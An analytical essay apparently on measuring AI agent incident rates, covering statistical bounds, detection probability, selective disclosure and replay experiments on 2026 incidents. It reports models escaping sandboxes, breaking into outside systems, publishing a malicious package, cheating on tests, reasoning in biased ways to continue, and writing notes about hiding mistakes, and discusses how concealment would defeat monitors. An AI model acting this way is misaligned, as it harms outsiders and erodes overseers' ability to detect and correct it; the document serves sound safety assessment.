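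Influence of this kind raises the rate as well as making it less certain. Suppose that one agent in 1,000 cheats when working alone. Among 16,000 solitary agents, about 16 would cheat. If the same number of agents worked in 1,000 teams of 16, about 16 teams would include an agent that cheated without being influenced, and if cheating always spread to the whole team, about 250 agents would cheat. A developer that tested only solitary agents would measure their rate correctly, but that rate would be too low for users who run the agents in teams.

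These results are limited because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and most of the agents were copies of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, which gives an upper bound of 3.5 per cent on its rate of failing to report if the cases were independent. But most of Vaid's conditions used 14 problems with six runs of each. If these 84 cases followed that pattern and the correlation within a problem was 0.5, they were equivalent to 24 independent runs, and the upper bound is about 12 per cent.

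### A small doubt about independence

An assessor usually does not know whether runs are correlated. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, analysed the case where the assessor only suspects that they are. They used conservative Bayesian inference with a model that has two parameters, the failure rate and the probability that a failure follows a failure. If that probability is higher than the failure rate, failures come in bursts.

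In the extreme case, every test has the same result as the first, so a million clean tests contain no more information than one. This could happen if all the tests were easy in the same way, or if a fault in the checking procedure hid every failure.

A slight doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly weaken a claim about reliability. In one of their examples, software passes 100,000 tests without a failure, and the assessor wants 99 per cent confidence in an upper bound on the failure rate. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, the bound is 4.7 in 100,000. If the assessor thinks there is a 0.35 per cent chance that the tests are positively correlated, the bound rises to 1 in 10.

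More clean tests can eventually lower the assessor's confidence. Suppose the assessor believes that even good software fails occasionally. A very long clean record is then unlikely if the tests are independent, but it remains likely if they all give the same result. As the record grows, the assessor gives more weight to the second possibility, under which many tests provide no more evidence than one.

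Confidence doesn't fall in this way if the failure rate might be exactly zero, because perfect software would also produce an endless clean record. It does reach a ceiling. If θ is again the prior probability of a zero rate, and φ (phi) is the probability that the runs are positively correlated, then for any strict claim about the rate the ceiling is approximately

θ / (θ + φ)

This changes the earlier results for deliberate escape attempts in the July review. With θ at 0.5, the conservative formula gave over 99.9 per cent confidence that attempts occur in at most 1 in 10,000 runs. An assessor who also assigns a 5 per cent probability to correlation cannot exceed 91 per cent confidence, however many clean runs there are. With θ at 0.1, the maximum is 67 per cent.

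A few failures can help here, though each one makes more testing necessary. If some tests fail and the ones around them succeed, the tests aren't all bound to give the same result, and confidence can then grow towards certainty as further successes accumulate. Anthropic's three incidents show that its tests could produce a break-in and that its review could find one. Sabotage never appeared, so there is no similar reassurance that the tests could produce it or that the review could find it.

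These are worst cases, and assuming independence is not always so dangerous. Salako and Zhao note earlier work in which a modest positive correlation gave bounds similar to those for independent tests. An assessor can also reduce φ with other kinds of evidence, such as checks that the test cases vary in difficulty and that the checking procedure catches planted failures. Gathering such evidence may be a better use of an AI developer's effort than another 100,000 runs of the same tests.

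### From one model or setting to another

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that it had monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents and found no alerts of the highest severity. For 10 million independent runs, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 3 in 10 million on the rate of such alerts. The Hugging Face attack happened within the next four months.

The March record may still have been accurate, because almost everything relevant had changed by July. The agents in July were taking a hacking test, with many tasks that no model had solved, instead of doing ordinary programming. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The monitors that covered most of OpenAI's coding agents did not run on these tests. For the July situation, f was roughly zero in the March record, so the record contained almost no trials of it.

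The new model can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released, also took part. Its agents copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. The software and instructions around a model also matter. In a test that OpenAI built after the attack, giving a model the standard ChatGPT instructions and tools could make it more than 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems. We therefore can't use a clean record with those protections to judge the same model without them, or a bad record without them to judge it with them, so the July attack is a poor guide to how often ChatGPT will do such things for its users.

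A model can change during training too. OpenAI found that serious unauthorised communication between agents became more frequent over a training run that contributed to the research model. A developer that pooled runs from early and late versions would get an average incident rate that described neither version.

More capable models may also meet situations that their predecessors never reached. OpenAI says that its earlier models would stop and return to the user when they hit the limits of a sandbox. Its long-running model often kept trying, and some of its failures were ones that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the failures, trained the model further and added monitoring of whole runs instead of single actions. It found that models which did better on these tests also behaved more safely in use, which is good evidence that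 results can transfer when the tests resemble the work. It also reported no serious evasion of safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access, but without the number of runs, this doesn't give an upper bound on the rate of serious evasion.

Comparisons between models may not carry over either. Opus 5.5 was the most honest model in Vaid's experiments, but Vaid cites another study from 2026 in which its predecessor, Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did. The two studies used different models, tasks and set-ups, so nobody can say which of these explains the contrast.

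Reliability engineers deal with this by requiring tests to follow the *operational profile*, meaning that each kind of input appears as often in testing as it will in use. The alternative is to measure each situation separately and recombine the results. Suppose an agent oversteps in 10 per cent of impossible tasks and in one in a million other tasks. If one test task in 10,000 is impossible, the tests show a rate of 1.1 in 100,000. If users set impossible tasks one time in 100, the rate in use is about 1 in 1,000, some 90 times higher. You could predict this from both values of d, but not from the overall test rate alone.

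Recombining results requires detailed records. In their work on driverless cars, Salako and Muhammad confine each calculation to one "operational slice", such as driving in a city by day on dry roads, at a junction with traffic lights, at 10 to 15 metres per second, with version 5.2 of the software. They also cite a comparison by Popov, in which a method designed to be conservative sometimes gave too favourable an answer because it ignored the car's different modes of operation. Pooling situations can therefore make even a cautious assessment too optimistic, as well as hide differences between the situations.

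For an AI agent, the equivalent slice would specify the model version, the instructions and tools around it, which safeguards were on, and whether the agent could reach the internet, complete the task legitimately, and see other agents' work. Few slices would contain close to 141,006 runs. The bound for each would be much wider than the pooled one, and the log would contain no trials for a combination that had never arisen.

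## Which incidents are seen at all?

A run in Anthropic's review counts as uneventful if nobody found anything wrong with it, but something may still have gone wrong. The earlier bounds assumed that every incident is recorded. The *detection probability* is the chance that an incident is recorded.

An incident has to pass four stages before people outside the company see it. Someone has to notice it at the time or find it in a later search, judge it worth recording, and decide to publish it. Outsiders then have to come across the publication. An incident with a 90 per cent chance of passing each stage has a 66 per cent chance of passing all four. If the chance at each stage is 60 per cent, the overall chance is only 13 per cent.

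### How Anthropic found its incidents

Nobody at Anthropic noticed any of the four incidents while they were happening. The earliest of the three incidents disclosed in July dated from April, but Anthropic began its review only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. It identified all three the next day. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins either. Anthropic learned of the malicious package only from its own review, although PyPI had already removed it.

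Anthropic's count of such incidents rose from zero on 22 July to three on 24 July, but not because the models had done anything new.

The fourth incident happened in January but was not discovered until August. The first search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic came across them while gathering files for an upcoming investigation of the incidents by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

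Anthropic's wider search of 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents again. This is a small test of the search, and Anthropic already knew what the four incidents looked like. By the arithmetic used for clean runs, a search that finds all four known incidents could still have a detection probability as low as 47 per cent.

Other organisations began finding cases once they looked. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes the actions AISI had catalogued and an incident with OpenAI's models, in tests involving Irregular, that closely resembled Anthropic's. However, METR (2026) reported at the end of August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

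Ciaran Martin, founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together several different failures. OpenAI's agents had found a way out of containment, Anthropic and Meta had run tests with an accidental internet connection, and AISI had allowed access on purpose. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," he said. The Washington Post, in an article listed in the AI Incident Database, reported that OpenAI's staff did not notice for weeks what its models had begun doing in hacking tests that spring. The cluster of incidents in summer 2026 therefore partly reflects when people started looking.

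### If malign incidents are harder to detect

A low detection probability is easy to allow for if it is the same for every incident. If a search finds one incident in ten, 141,006 clean runs provide as much evidence as 14,100 runs with perfect detection, and the upper bound on the rate of escape attempts rises from 2.1 to 21 in 100,000. The malign share among detected incidents would still be about the same as among all incidents, because the search would miss the same proportion of benign and malign ones.

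Unequal detection distorts the share as well. If B is the detection probability for benign incidents and M the detection probability for malign ones, the malign share of detected incidents is

qM / (qM + (1 − q)B)

Suppose that 30 per cent of incidents are malign, and that the developer detects 90 per cent of benign incidents but only 10 per cent of malign ones. Out of 1,000 incidents, it finds 630 of the 700 benign ones and 30 of the 300 malign ones, so about 95 per cent of the incidents it knows about are benign. The chance that four detected incidents are all benign is 0.9545⁴, or 83 per cent. If the developer detected both kinds at the same rate, the chance would be 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent.

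If a model never causes a malign incident, all its detected incidents will be benign. With equal detection, four benign incidents favour this harmless model over the previous one by about 4.2 to 1. With unequal detection they favour it by only 1.2 to 1, because both models would probably produce that record. The developer would then need 31 benign incidents to get as much evidence as four provide with equal detection.

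The table varies the probability of detecting a malign incident and keeps the probability of detecting a benign one at 90 per cent. In the last column, the assessor initially thought it equally likely that 30 per cent of incidents are malign and that none are.

| Chance of detecting a malign incident | Share of detected incidents that are benign | Chance that four detected incidents are all benign | Probability, after four benign incidents, that 30% are malign |
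|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 24% | 19% |
| 50% | 81% | 43% | 30% |
| 10% | 95% | 83% | 45% |
| 1% | 99.5% | 98% | just under 50% |

Seeing more benign incidents lowers the upper limit on the malign share only slowly. If 10 per cent of malign incidents and 90 per cent of benign ones are detected, 59 benign incidents limit the malign share to 32 per cent, compared with 5 per cent if both kinds were equally likely to be detected.

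There is good reason to expect this kind of inequality, because a model that aims to deceive its developers has a motive to hide its actions, while one that makes an honest mistake does not. The better the deceptive model is at concealment, the smaller M becomes. A model that could hide all its malign acts would leave a record of only benign incidents, as would a model that never committed any. A benign record is therefore weaker evidence about a model that might be good at concealment than about one that clearly isn't.

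Detection can also be unequal when a model is not trying to hide anything. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its incidents, yet some monitors that caught the others would have been misled by the Mythos 5 run, the case that worried Anthropic most. In the same exercise, however, Anthropic's new live monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour, and the filters on another model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents disclosed in July.

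Some ways of finding misbehaviour depend on how the people affected react to it. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to find unknown problems from users' responses. This can reveal failures that no tester thought of, but it can miss false answers that users believe, since they have no reason to object to them.

Developers could also detect a larger share of malign incidents than of benign ones, because they search hardest for sabotage and deception and may overlook an agent that wasted an hour on the wrong file. If a developer detected 90 per cent of malign incidents and 10 per cent of benign ones, about 79 per cent of its detected incidents would be malign when the true share was 30 per cent. Four benign detections in a row would then have a probability of about 0.2 per cent, and would be strong evidence that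 the true share was below 30 per cent. How reassuring a benign record is therefore depends on M and B, which can't be determined from the record itself.

### Checking the search

A developer can measure detection probability by planting, say, 59 made-up transcripts of malign behaviour among real ones, without telling the people or systems doing the search. If the search finds all 59, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that it detects at least 95 per cent of similar incidents. If it detected both benign and malign incidents at that rate, four benign incidents would again favour the harmless model by about 4 to 1. But the planted examples contain only the kinds of concealment their writers could imagine.

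Reading a random sample of transcripts avoids that problem, because nobody has to decide beforehand what to look for. It can reveal common problems that a search misses, but it is a poor way to find rare ones. Of the 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's wider search, about 472 million were never flagged for closer review. If people read 3,000 of those at random and found no misbehaviour, the upper bound on its rate would be about 1 in 1,000, which would still allow for up to about 472,000 missed cases.

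A third check is to compare two searches. Suppose one search finds 20 incidents, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second search found half of the incidents on the first list, so it probably finds about half of all incidents, and the total is about 30. Since the two lists together contain 25, about five remain unseen. Ecologists use this method, called *capture–recapture*, to count animals. It works only if the searches are independent. If both miss the same kind of incident, their lists will overlap more and the estimated total will be too low. Both of Anthropic's searches used AI to recognise incidents, so their agreement on the first three is less reassuring than if people had done one of them.

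Records that the model does not write are valuable for the same reason. Network logs show which machines an agent contacted, regardless of what the agent said about them. Anthropic acknowledged that it and Irregular could have reviewed such logs more thoroughly.

Outside investigators can also choose what to look for. Anthropic's agreement with METR, initially for eight weeks, covers transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in October that METR's researchers had received the same access to internal systems as employees. If investigators with that much freedom search for concealed misbehaviour, find none, and can show that their methods detect planted cases, four benign incidents become much better evidence.

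### What companies disclose

Even after an event is found, it may be unclear whether it counts as an incident. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The figure, which came from unnamed sources, covered successful and failed attempts to get round safeguards, including some in tests meant to provoke misbehaviour. Most of the incidents were not known to have caused real-world harm.

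This does not contradict Anthropic's count of four, because Anthropic was counting break-ins to real systems and other events at least as severe. Mills cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5.5, which tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5 per cent of runs in a test that offered no other way to complete the task. At that rate, about 670,000 runs would produce 10,000 attempts. The sources said only that companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, which is too vague to turn the total into a rate.

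Outsiders sometimes disclose an incident before the company does. In early September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts by AI agents on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

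Volunteers then searched for similar traces elsewhere. By 10 September they had linked likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that agents made close to 30 edits between May and July to one of these sites, a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. Most of the finds were small, nobody had independently confirmed many of them, and the volunteers had not traced most of the new sites to a particular company. At that point OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki.

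The volunteers could find these traces because the agents had written on public pages, but they could not have found the message boards that agents built in OpenAI's internal package store. Usually only a company can discover what its agents do on its own systems, so outsiders depend on it to report what it finds.

On 16 September OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months, along with a policy on what it will report and how, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The policy is voluntary, so OpenAI can still keep cases to itself (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). The company admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal".

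In one of the six cases, a model in training wrote notes telling itself to disregard its normal constraints and feel no obligation to be subservient. OpenAI counted 27 occurrences. Another model left itself notes about concealing mistakes from the people overseeing it. Elsewhere, one model invented earnings data and another created a file to cite as a source.

At least three of these cases involve deception, which makes them malign on the definition used here. OpenAI selected the cases for being unexpected or concerning, so we can't infer from them that half of all incidents at the company are malign. The count of 27 is also hard to interpret without knowing how many times the model could have written such a note. OpenAI's reports are good evidence that these behaviours occur, but they can't provide p or q.

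### What outsiders collect

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, one of several public collections of AI incidents, lists 44 cases in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions. Eighteen came from METR's own tests. METR had judged more than 100 solutions in those tests to be cheating, and it picked the ones that seemed most interesting in a quick review. An AI agent found another 24 in public documents, and companies shared the last two anonymously.

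Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, and three came from an OpenAI blog post. Using those numbers to compare the two companies' models would penalise Anthropic for publishing more.

METR found elements of both overreach and deception in 25 of the 44 cases. No agent in the 44 cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could catch them all. The usual upper bound for zero cases in 44, which is 6.6 per cent, does not apply to AI incidents in general, because an incident in which the agent had erased the evidence would be among the least likely to enter the collection. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch.

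The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, searched posts on X for incidents of scheming. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) reports the search and defines scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that a model's developers or users did not intend. The researchers collected 3.39 million posts from October 2025 to March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained words suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat. A language model discarded about 95 per cent of these as irrelevant. A second model scored the other 183,420 from 0 to 9 for the strength of their evidence. It gave 895 posts a score of at least 5, and removing duplicates left 698 incidents.

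Many of the 698 incidents are not scheming in the full sense, because the collection includes related behaviour such as openly ignoring an instruction. About three-quarters scored 5, meaning the evidence was partial, the behaviour was minor or there was some doubt about the post's credibility. None scored 9, and only one scored 8. In that case, an agent published a blog post attacking the maintainer of a widely used Python library after he rejected its proposed change.

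Incidents rose by a factor of 4.9, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while posts that passed the first filter rose by a factor of only 1.7. The Guardian reported this as a sharp rise in scheming. On his podcast, Newport (*AI Reality Check*, 2026) objected that the incidents came mainly from home-made agents without safeguards, built with the free tool OpenClaw, and from the viral posts that followed. Bordoloi, a columnist for the website Sify, argued that the study's language went further than its data supported. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) had already warned researchers studying AI scheming against relying too much on anecdotes, a mistake it identifies in earlier attempts to teach language to apes.

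Newport's objection is a serious challenge to the trend. OpenClaw came out in November 2025, so its growing popularity could have multiplied the reports without any model becoming more inclined to scheme. The objection is weaker against individual cases. If a transcript of an agent ignoring repeated commands to stop is genuine, the agent ignored them regardless of who built it.

Shaffer Shane and his co-authors acknowledge that the rise could reflect wider use of agents or changes in what people report, and that they have no count of the interactions in which a model could have schemed but did not. They also acknowledge that some transcripts may be fake and that scheming is hard to tell apart from malfunction. They still expect the true rate to be higher than the rate in their data, because many users don't recognise such behaviour or can't share it.

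Two biases distort this collection in opposite directions. The search terms were chosen to find scheming, so the share of incidents that look malign is bound to be high. But users can post a screenshot of a lie only if they notice it, so successful deceptions are missing. Nobody can say which bias is larger, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

A third collection, Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, contains 3,607 user reports from the software site GitHub and the forums Hacker News and LessWrong. Reward Hacking in the Wild describes them as reports, not verified events. A language model sorted them by type and severity, classifying about 79 per cent as involving negligible or minor damage, 17 per cent significant damage and 3.4 per cent severe damage.

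The 3.4 per cent is an unreliable estimate of the chance that a given incident is severe. Users seldom report harmless slips, which pushes the figure up, but they also can't report damage they haven't discovered, which pushes it down. Only 15 of the 3,607 reports concern hidden backdoors, or secret ways into a piece of software. That may be because agents rarely create them or because users rarely find them.

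### Voluntary and mandatory reporting

Researchers can seldom check a public collection of incidents against a complete count. Driverless cars are an exception, because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the AI Incident Database, which relies largely on news stories.

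Between 2019 and early 2025, the database never recorded more than four driverless-car incidents in a month, while California received as many as 22 collision reports. The database recorded nothing in 54 per cent of months, although companies reported at least one collision every month. Its lower counts are unsurprising, since minor collisions are not newsworthy, but its failure to follow the trend in collision reports is more serious. The correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.12, and allowing for delays in news coverage raised it to no more than 0.20.

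Abraham and colleagues also used one set of rules to assign each month to a phase, such as "rapid expansion", first from the database and then from the mandatory reports. The two phases matched in 15.3 per cent of months, and chance alone would have produced 9.7 per cent. *Cohen's kappa* expresses agreement beyond chance as a fraction of the most that was possible:

(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

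Perfect agreement would give 1 and chance agreement 0, so the phases from the database said almost nothing about those from the mandatory reports.

People who knew the industry learned more from the same database by reading the individual stories. They could identify when Cruise began operating in California and when it withdrew. These events changed how much driverless driving took place, but not how safe the cars were.

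For AI agents, mandatory reporting would help most at the disclosure stage, because companies could no longer choose which qualifying incidents to publish. Companies would also no longer look worse than others for disclosing more. If the rules also required companies to report their total number of runs, outsiders could calculate incident rates.

Mandatory reporting would help less with incidents that nobody notices. European rules give companies between 2 and 15 days to report a serious AI incident, according to Shaffer Shane and colleagues, but a company must first know that the incident happened. A collision usually leaves a damaged car and a witness, whereas an agent's misbehaviour may leave only a transcript among millions of others.

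A duty to report incidents can discourage companies from searching for them, because companies have less to report if they find less. Anthropic would have had three known incidents instead of four if it had not gathered more files for METR in August. Regulators could reduce this incentive by requiring companies to report how many runs they searched, what they searched for and what fraction of planted incidents they found. Regulators could then distinguish a company that had not searched from one that had searched well and found nothing.

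Unlike mandatory reporting, voluntary reporting can cover behaviour that no legal definition anticipated. A rule about serious incidents might well have left out a model's notes to itself in training, since they harmed nobody. Reports could be mandatory for defined events and voluntary for whatever else seems worth knowing.

### Catastrophes that leave nobody to record them

Some catastrophes would kill everyone who might have recorded them, so nobody will ever find one in their own past. No search or reporting rule can correct this selection effect. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) called the resulting gap in the record the *anthropic shadow*. The term comes from the Greek word for human being, not from the AI company Anthropic.

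Their argument has the same form as the calculation for malign incidents, with survival in place of detection. Suppose that half of all planets like ours suffer a certain catastrophe, and that observers survive on a tenth of those. Only 1 in 11 of the planets that still have observers will have had the catastrophe. Observers who estimate the risk from their own planet's history will therefore tend to underestimate it.

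We could not have observed a catastrophe that wiped us out, but Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that this does not bias our estimates of how common such catastrophes are. Our survival would have been less likely if they were common, so a long history without one is still evidence that they are rare.

Their disagreement concerns only events that would leave no one alive to record them. If a model breaks into a company or sabotages its developer's code, plenty of people are still around who could find out, so the anthropic shadow does not apply to the 141,006 runs. At most, it limits what anyone can infer from the fact that no AI system has yet caused human extinction.

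## How firm is the judgement that an incident was benign?

The bounds on the malign share, q, assume that investigators label every incident correctly. Investigators can usually establish how much harm an incident did, but motive is harder because they have to infer what the model was trying to do, and what it believed, from its actions, its written reasoning and its answers to questions. Anthropic changed its view of its three July incidents within six weeks, mostly because it studied the same runs more closely.

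### From a faulty set-up to a faulty model

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic blamed the set-up more than the models' alignment because the models had mostly described the systems they found as part of the exercise. The exercise required them to attack something, so this false belief seemed to explain the harm, and Anthropic thought it was arguably reasonable. Even then, Anthropic criticised Mythos 5 for going to lengths that fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed.

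In September, Anthropic found two faults in the models themselves, more severe in some incidents than in others. The models showed *biased reasoning*, interpreting evidence selectively to justify carrying on, and *recklessness*, persisting with a task even when this could do harm. Anthropic also regretted making "such strong claims" in July about what Claude believed when its only basis was what Claude said it believed. The company had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, and the experiments that changed its mind came later.

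Anthropic upheld part of the July account. It still found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents, and no attempt to conceal evidence or evade oversight. It considered the faults more severe than any it had reported before, but not new in kind. In an earlier business test, for example, Claude Fable 5 had found reasons to take part in price-fixing after calling it unethical.

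The three incidents therefore still count as benign in motive, a category that includes reckless acts as well as honest mistakes. But the July account was reassuring mainly because it made them look like honest mistakes.

### The same evidence, one piece at a time

The strongest reason to doubt the July account comes from Mythos 5, the model that published the malicious package. Anthropic separately showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each item the model had received during the run, such as a web page or the result of a command, and asked whether it came from a real system or a simulated one. The copies judged 79 per cent of the items likely to be real. In its reasoning during the run, the model had clearly treated only three items, or about 1 per cent, as real. It had described 72 per cent as part of the simulation and had not considered the question for the other 27 per cent.

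This difference does not prove bias on its own. The fresh copies were asked a direct question and did not see the earlier part of the run, where Anthropic had said there was no internet access. A model with good reason to expect a simulation should discount a few realistic details, because test designers include them on purpose.

But that discount should shrink as evidence accumulates. Suppose a model starts out 99 per cent sure that it is in a simulation, and each realistic sign is four times as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. If the signs are independent, three of them raise the probability of the real internet from 1 per cent to 39 per cent, and a fourth raises it to 72 per cent. In practice the signs are not independent, since a thorough simulation would fake many of them together. Even so, Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions and never systematically tested whether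 its surroundings were real.

Anthropic also paused the run at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it said they might in about 88 per cent of its answers. Within another 200 actions the figure had fallen to about 15 per cent, and it was near zero when the model published the package. Meanwhile, the model had been seeing more evidence that the internet was real, so an unbiased reader should have become more likely to say that real systems might be affected.

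Other answers were inconsistent too. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 13 per cent of the time in ordinary questioning and 27 per cent when Anthropic described the question as a private note that operators would not read. When the model admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7 per cent.

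These contradictory answers cannot all be honest reports of what the model believed, but we cannot tell from them which ones were. Anthropic found that small changes in wording affected the answers, and found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading. It also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, this text contained some indication that the surroundings were real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence, because the tools' output is sometimes fabricated.

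### Replays with altered evidence

If a false belief caused the harmful behavior, correcting the belief should change the behavior. Anthropic tested this by restarting Mythos 5 from two points in the run, altering what it had just seen to make its surroundings look either more real or more fake, and letting it continue for five turns.

When Mythos 5 was about to commit to the plan, stronger signs that the target was real raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11 per cent to 88 per cent. But it acted outside its sandbox in about 45 per cent of replays either way. In one replay it wrote that it seemed to have reached either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and added "proceeding regardless".

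Mythos 5 changed its behaviour only when Anthropic removed all doubt that the host was real. After Anthropic inserted a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. Whether the harm was real therefore made a difference to the model's behaviour, but it acted as if any doubt allowed it to continue, which is reckless when a mistake would harm strangers.

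Reminders had a similarly limited effect. When Anthropic added a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope, Mythos 5 stopped in 90 per cent of replays if the message was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent if three more turns had passed. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model continues largely because it has already started. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the other two incidents.

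The research model responded differently. It always backed off when Anthropic wrote into its reasoning that the target was real, and never did when Anthropic wrote instead that the internet was simulated. When Anthropic changed the instructions to let it abandon a broken task without penalty, the model gave up in every replay within four turns of discovering that its target had gone. This supports part of the July account, because the original set-up had not given the model that option.

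Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real, so any mistake was about permission. When Anthropic questioned it, 89 per cent of its answers described the company as real and 75 per cent claimed authorisation to be there. When Anthropic then asked who had given that authorisation, the model always conceded that it had none. In unchanged replays, it acted against the company's systems 69 per cent of the time. Adding a registration record showing that the business had existed for years made almost no difference. A notice prohibiting access cut the figure to 23 per cent, nearly all of it read-only, and a direct instruction cut it to zero.

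Of the three, Opus 4.7 comes closest to having made an honest mistake, because correcting its belief fixed most of its conduct. Its fault was that it rarely checked ownership or permission, which it raised unprompted in only 1.5 per cent of replays.

These experiments have weaknesses. Each replay began with a history of actions leading up to the misbehaviour, which may have encouraged more of it. Anthropic also relied on AI graders whose work it could not fully check by hand. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than the individual percentages, and the case against Mythos 5 rests mainly on such comparisons.

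### Would another model have done the same?

A faulty set-up might lead careful and reckless models to commit the same break-ins, in which case we could learn little about the models from the incidents. Anthropic tested this by giving other models one turn at the decisive point of each run, with the original model's actions as their history. The table shows roughly how often each model chose not to proceed.

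| Model taking the turn | Mythos 5's run | Research model's run | Opus 4.7's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model from the original incident | 23% | near 0% | 17% |
| Opus 5 | 100% | near 0% | 48% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 85% | 75% | 82% |

Every model in a column faced the same situation, so the set-up cannot explain the differences between them. Opus 5 always held back in Mythos 5's run but almost never did in the research model's, so one good result is not enough to call a model careful. The test covered only a single turn with another model's history, though, so it doesn't show what Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 would have done from the beginning.

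Anthropic therefore built simulated hacking exercises that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. An automated auditor created the simulated environment and tried to provoke misbehaviour. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person, planting a malicious package or breaking into an outsider's system. Out of 150 runs, Mythos 5 did so in 82 per cent, Opus 5 in 31 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent. Opus 4.7 did so in 22 per cent.

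Anthropic gives several reasons not to treat these percentages as rates of misbehaviour in actual use. The auditor was trying to provoke the models, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce. Anthropic also doesn't know how often users set impossible tasks or leave permission unclear. The results also depend on details of how the auditor works.

The results are also hard to interpret because the models were right that they were in a simulation. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had described the situation as fake in some way. Mythos 5 usually treated everything as simulated, but in 24 per cent of its harmful runs it accepted that the computer systems were real and took the people for bots or actors. A model that correctly recognises a test may be less dangerous than its score suggests, but this is a weak excuse for Mythos 5, which had reasoned the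 same way on the real internet and been wrong.

The ranking of models also depended on the test. When Anthropic gave models tasks they could finish only by getting past the limits of a simulated sandbox, Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross those limits in 70 per cent of runs, Mythos 5 in 59 per cent, Opus 5 in 15 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in none. In a simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack, none of the production models attacked, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flawed grading did so in 38 per cent of runs.

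That last result suggests that training affects this kind of conduct, and Anthropic found other evidence of this with Mythos 5. It trained one version with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when a task was impossible, and another without them. It released the version without them, partly because its employees found it more usable, and now calls leaving the exercises out a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with more exercises of this type averaged 2.8 on a scale of biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic has not found a single root cause, but the fault was at least partly in the model.

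### What the Hugging Face agents wanted

The attack on Hugging Face raises the same question about motive. Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack with Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board.

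They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test would score them. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to pass anyway. They already knew how to produce the right final answer, but wrongly believed that a second check would read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained by cheating. They hoped to find clues about the scoring on Hugging Face's systems.

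Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour for recruitment, 97 showed an interest in the scoring system, which was the main motive for about 60. About 30 were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. An AI model assigned these motives, and the investigators did not have time to check its work closely.

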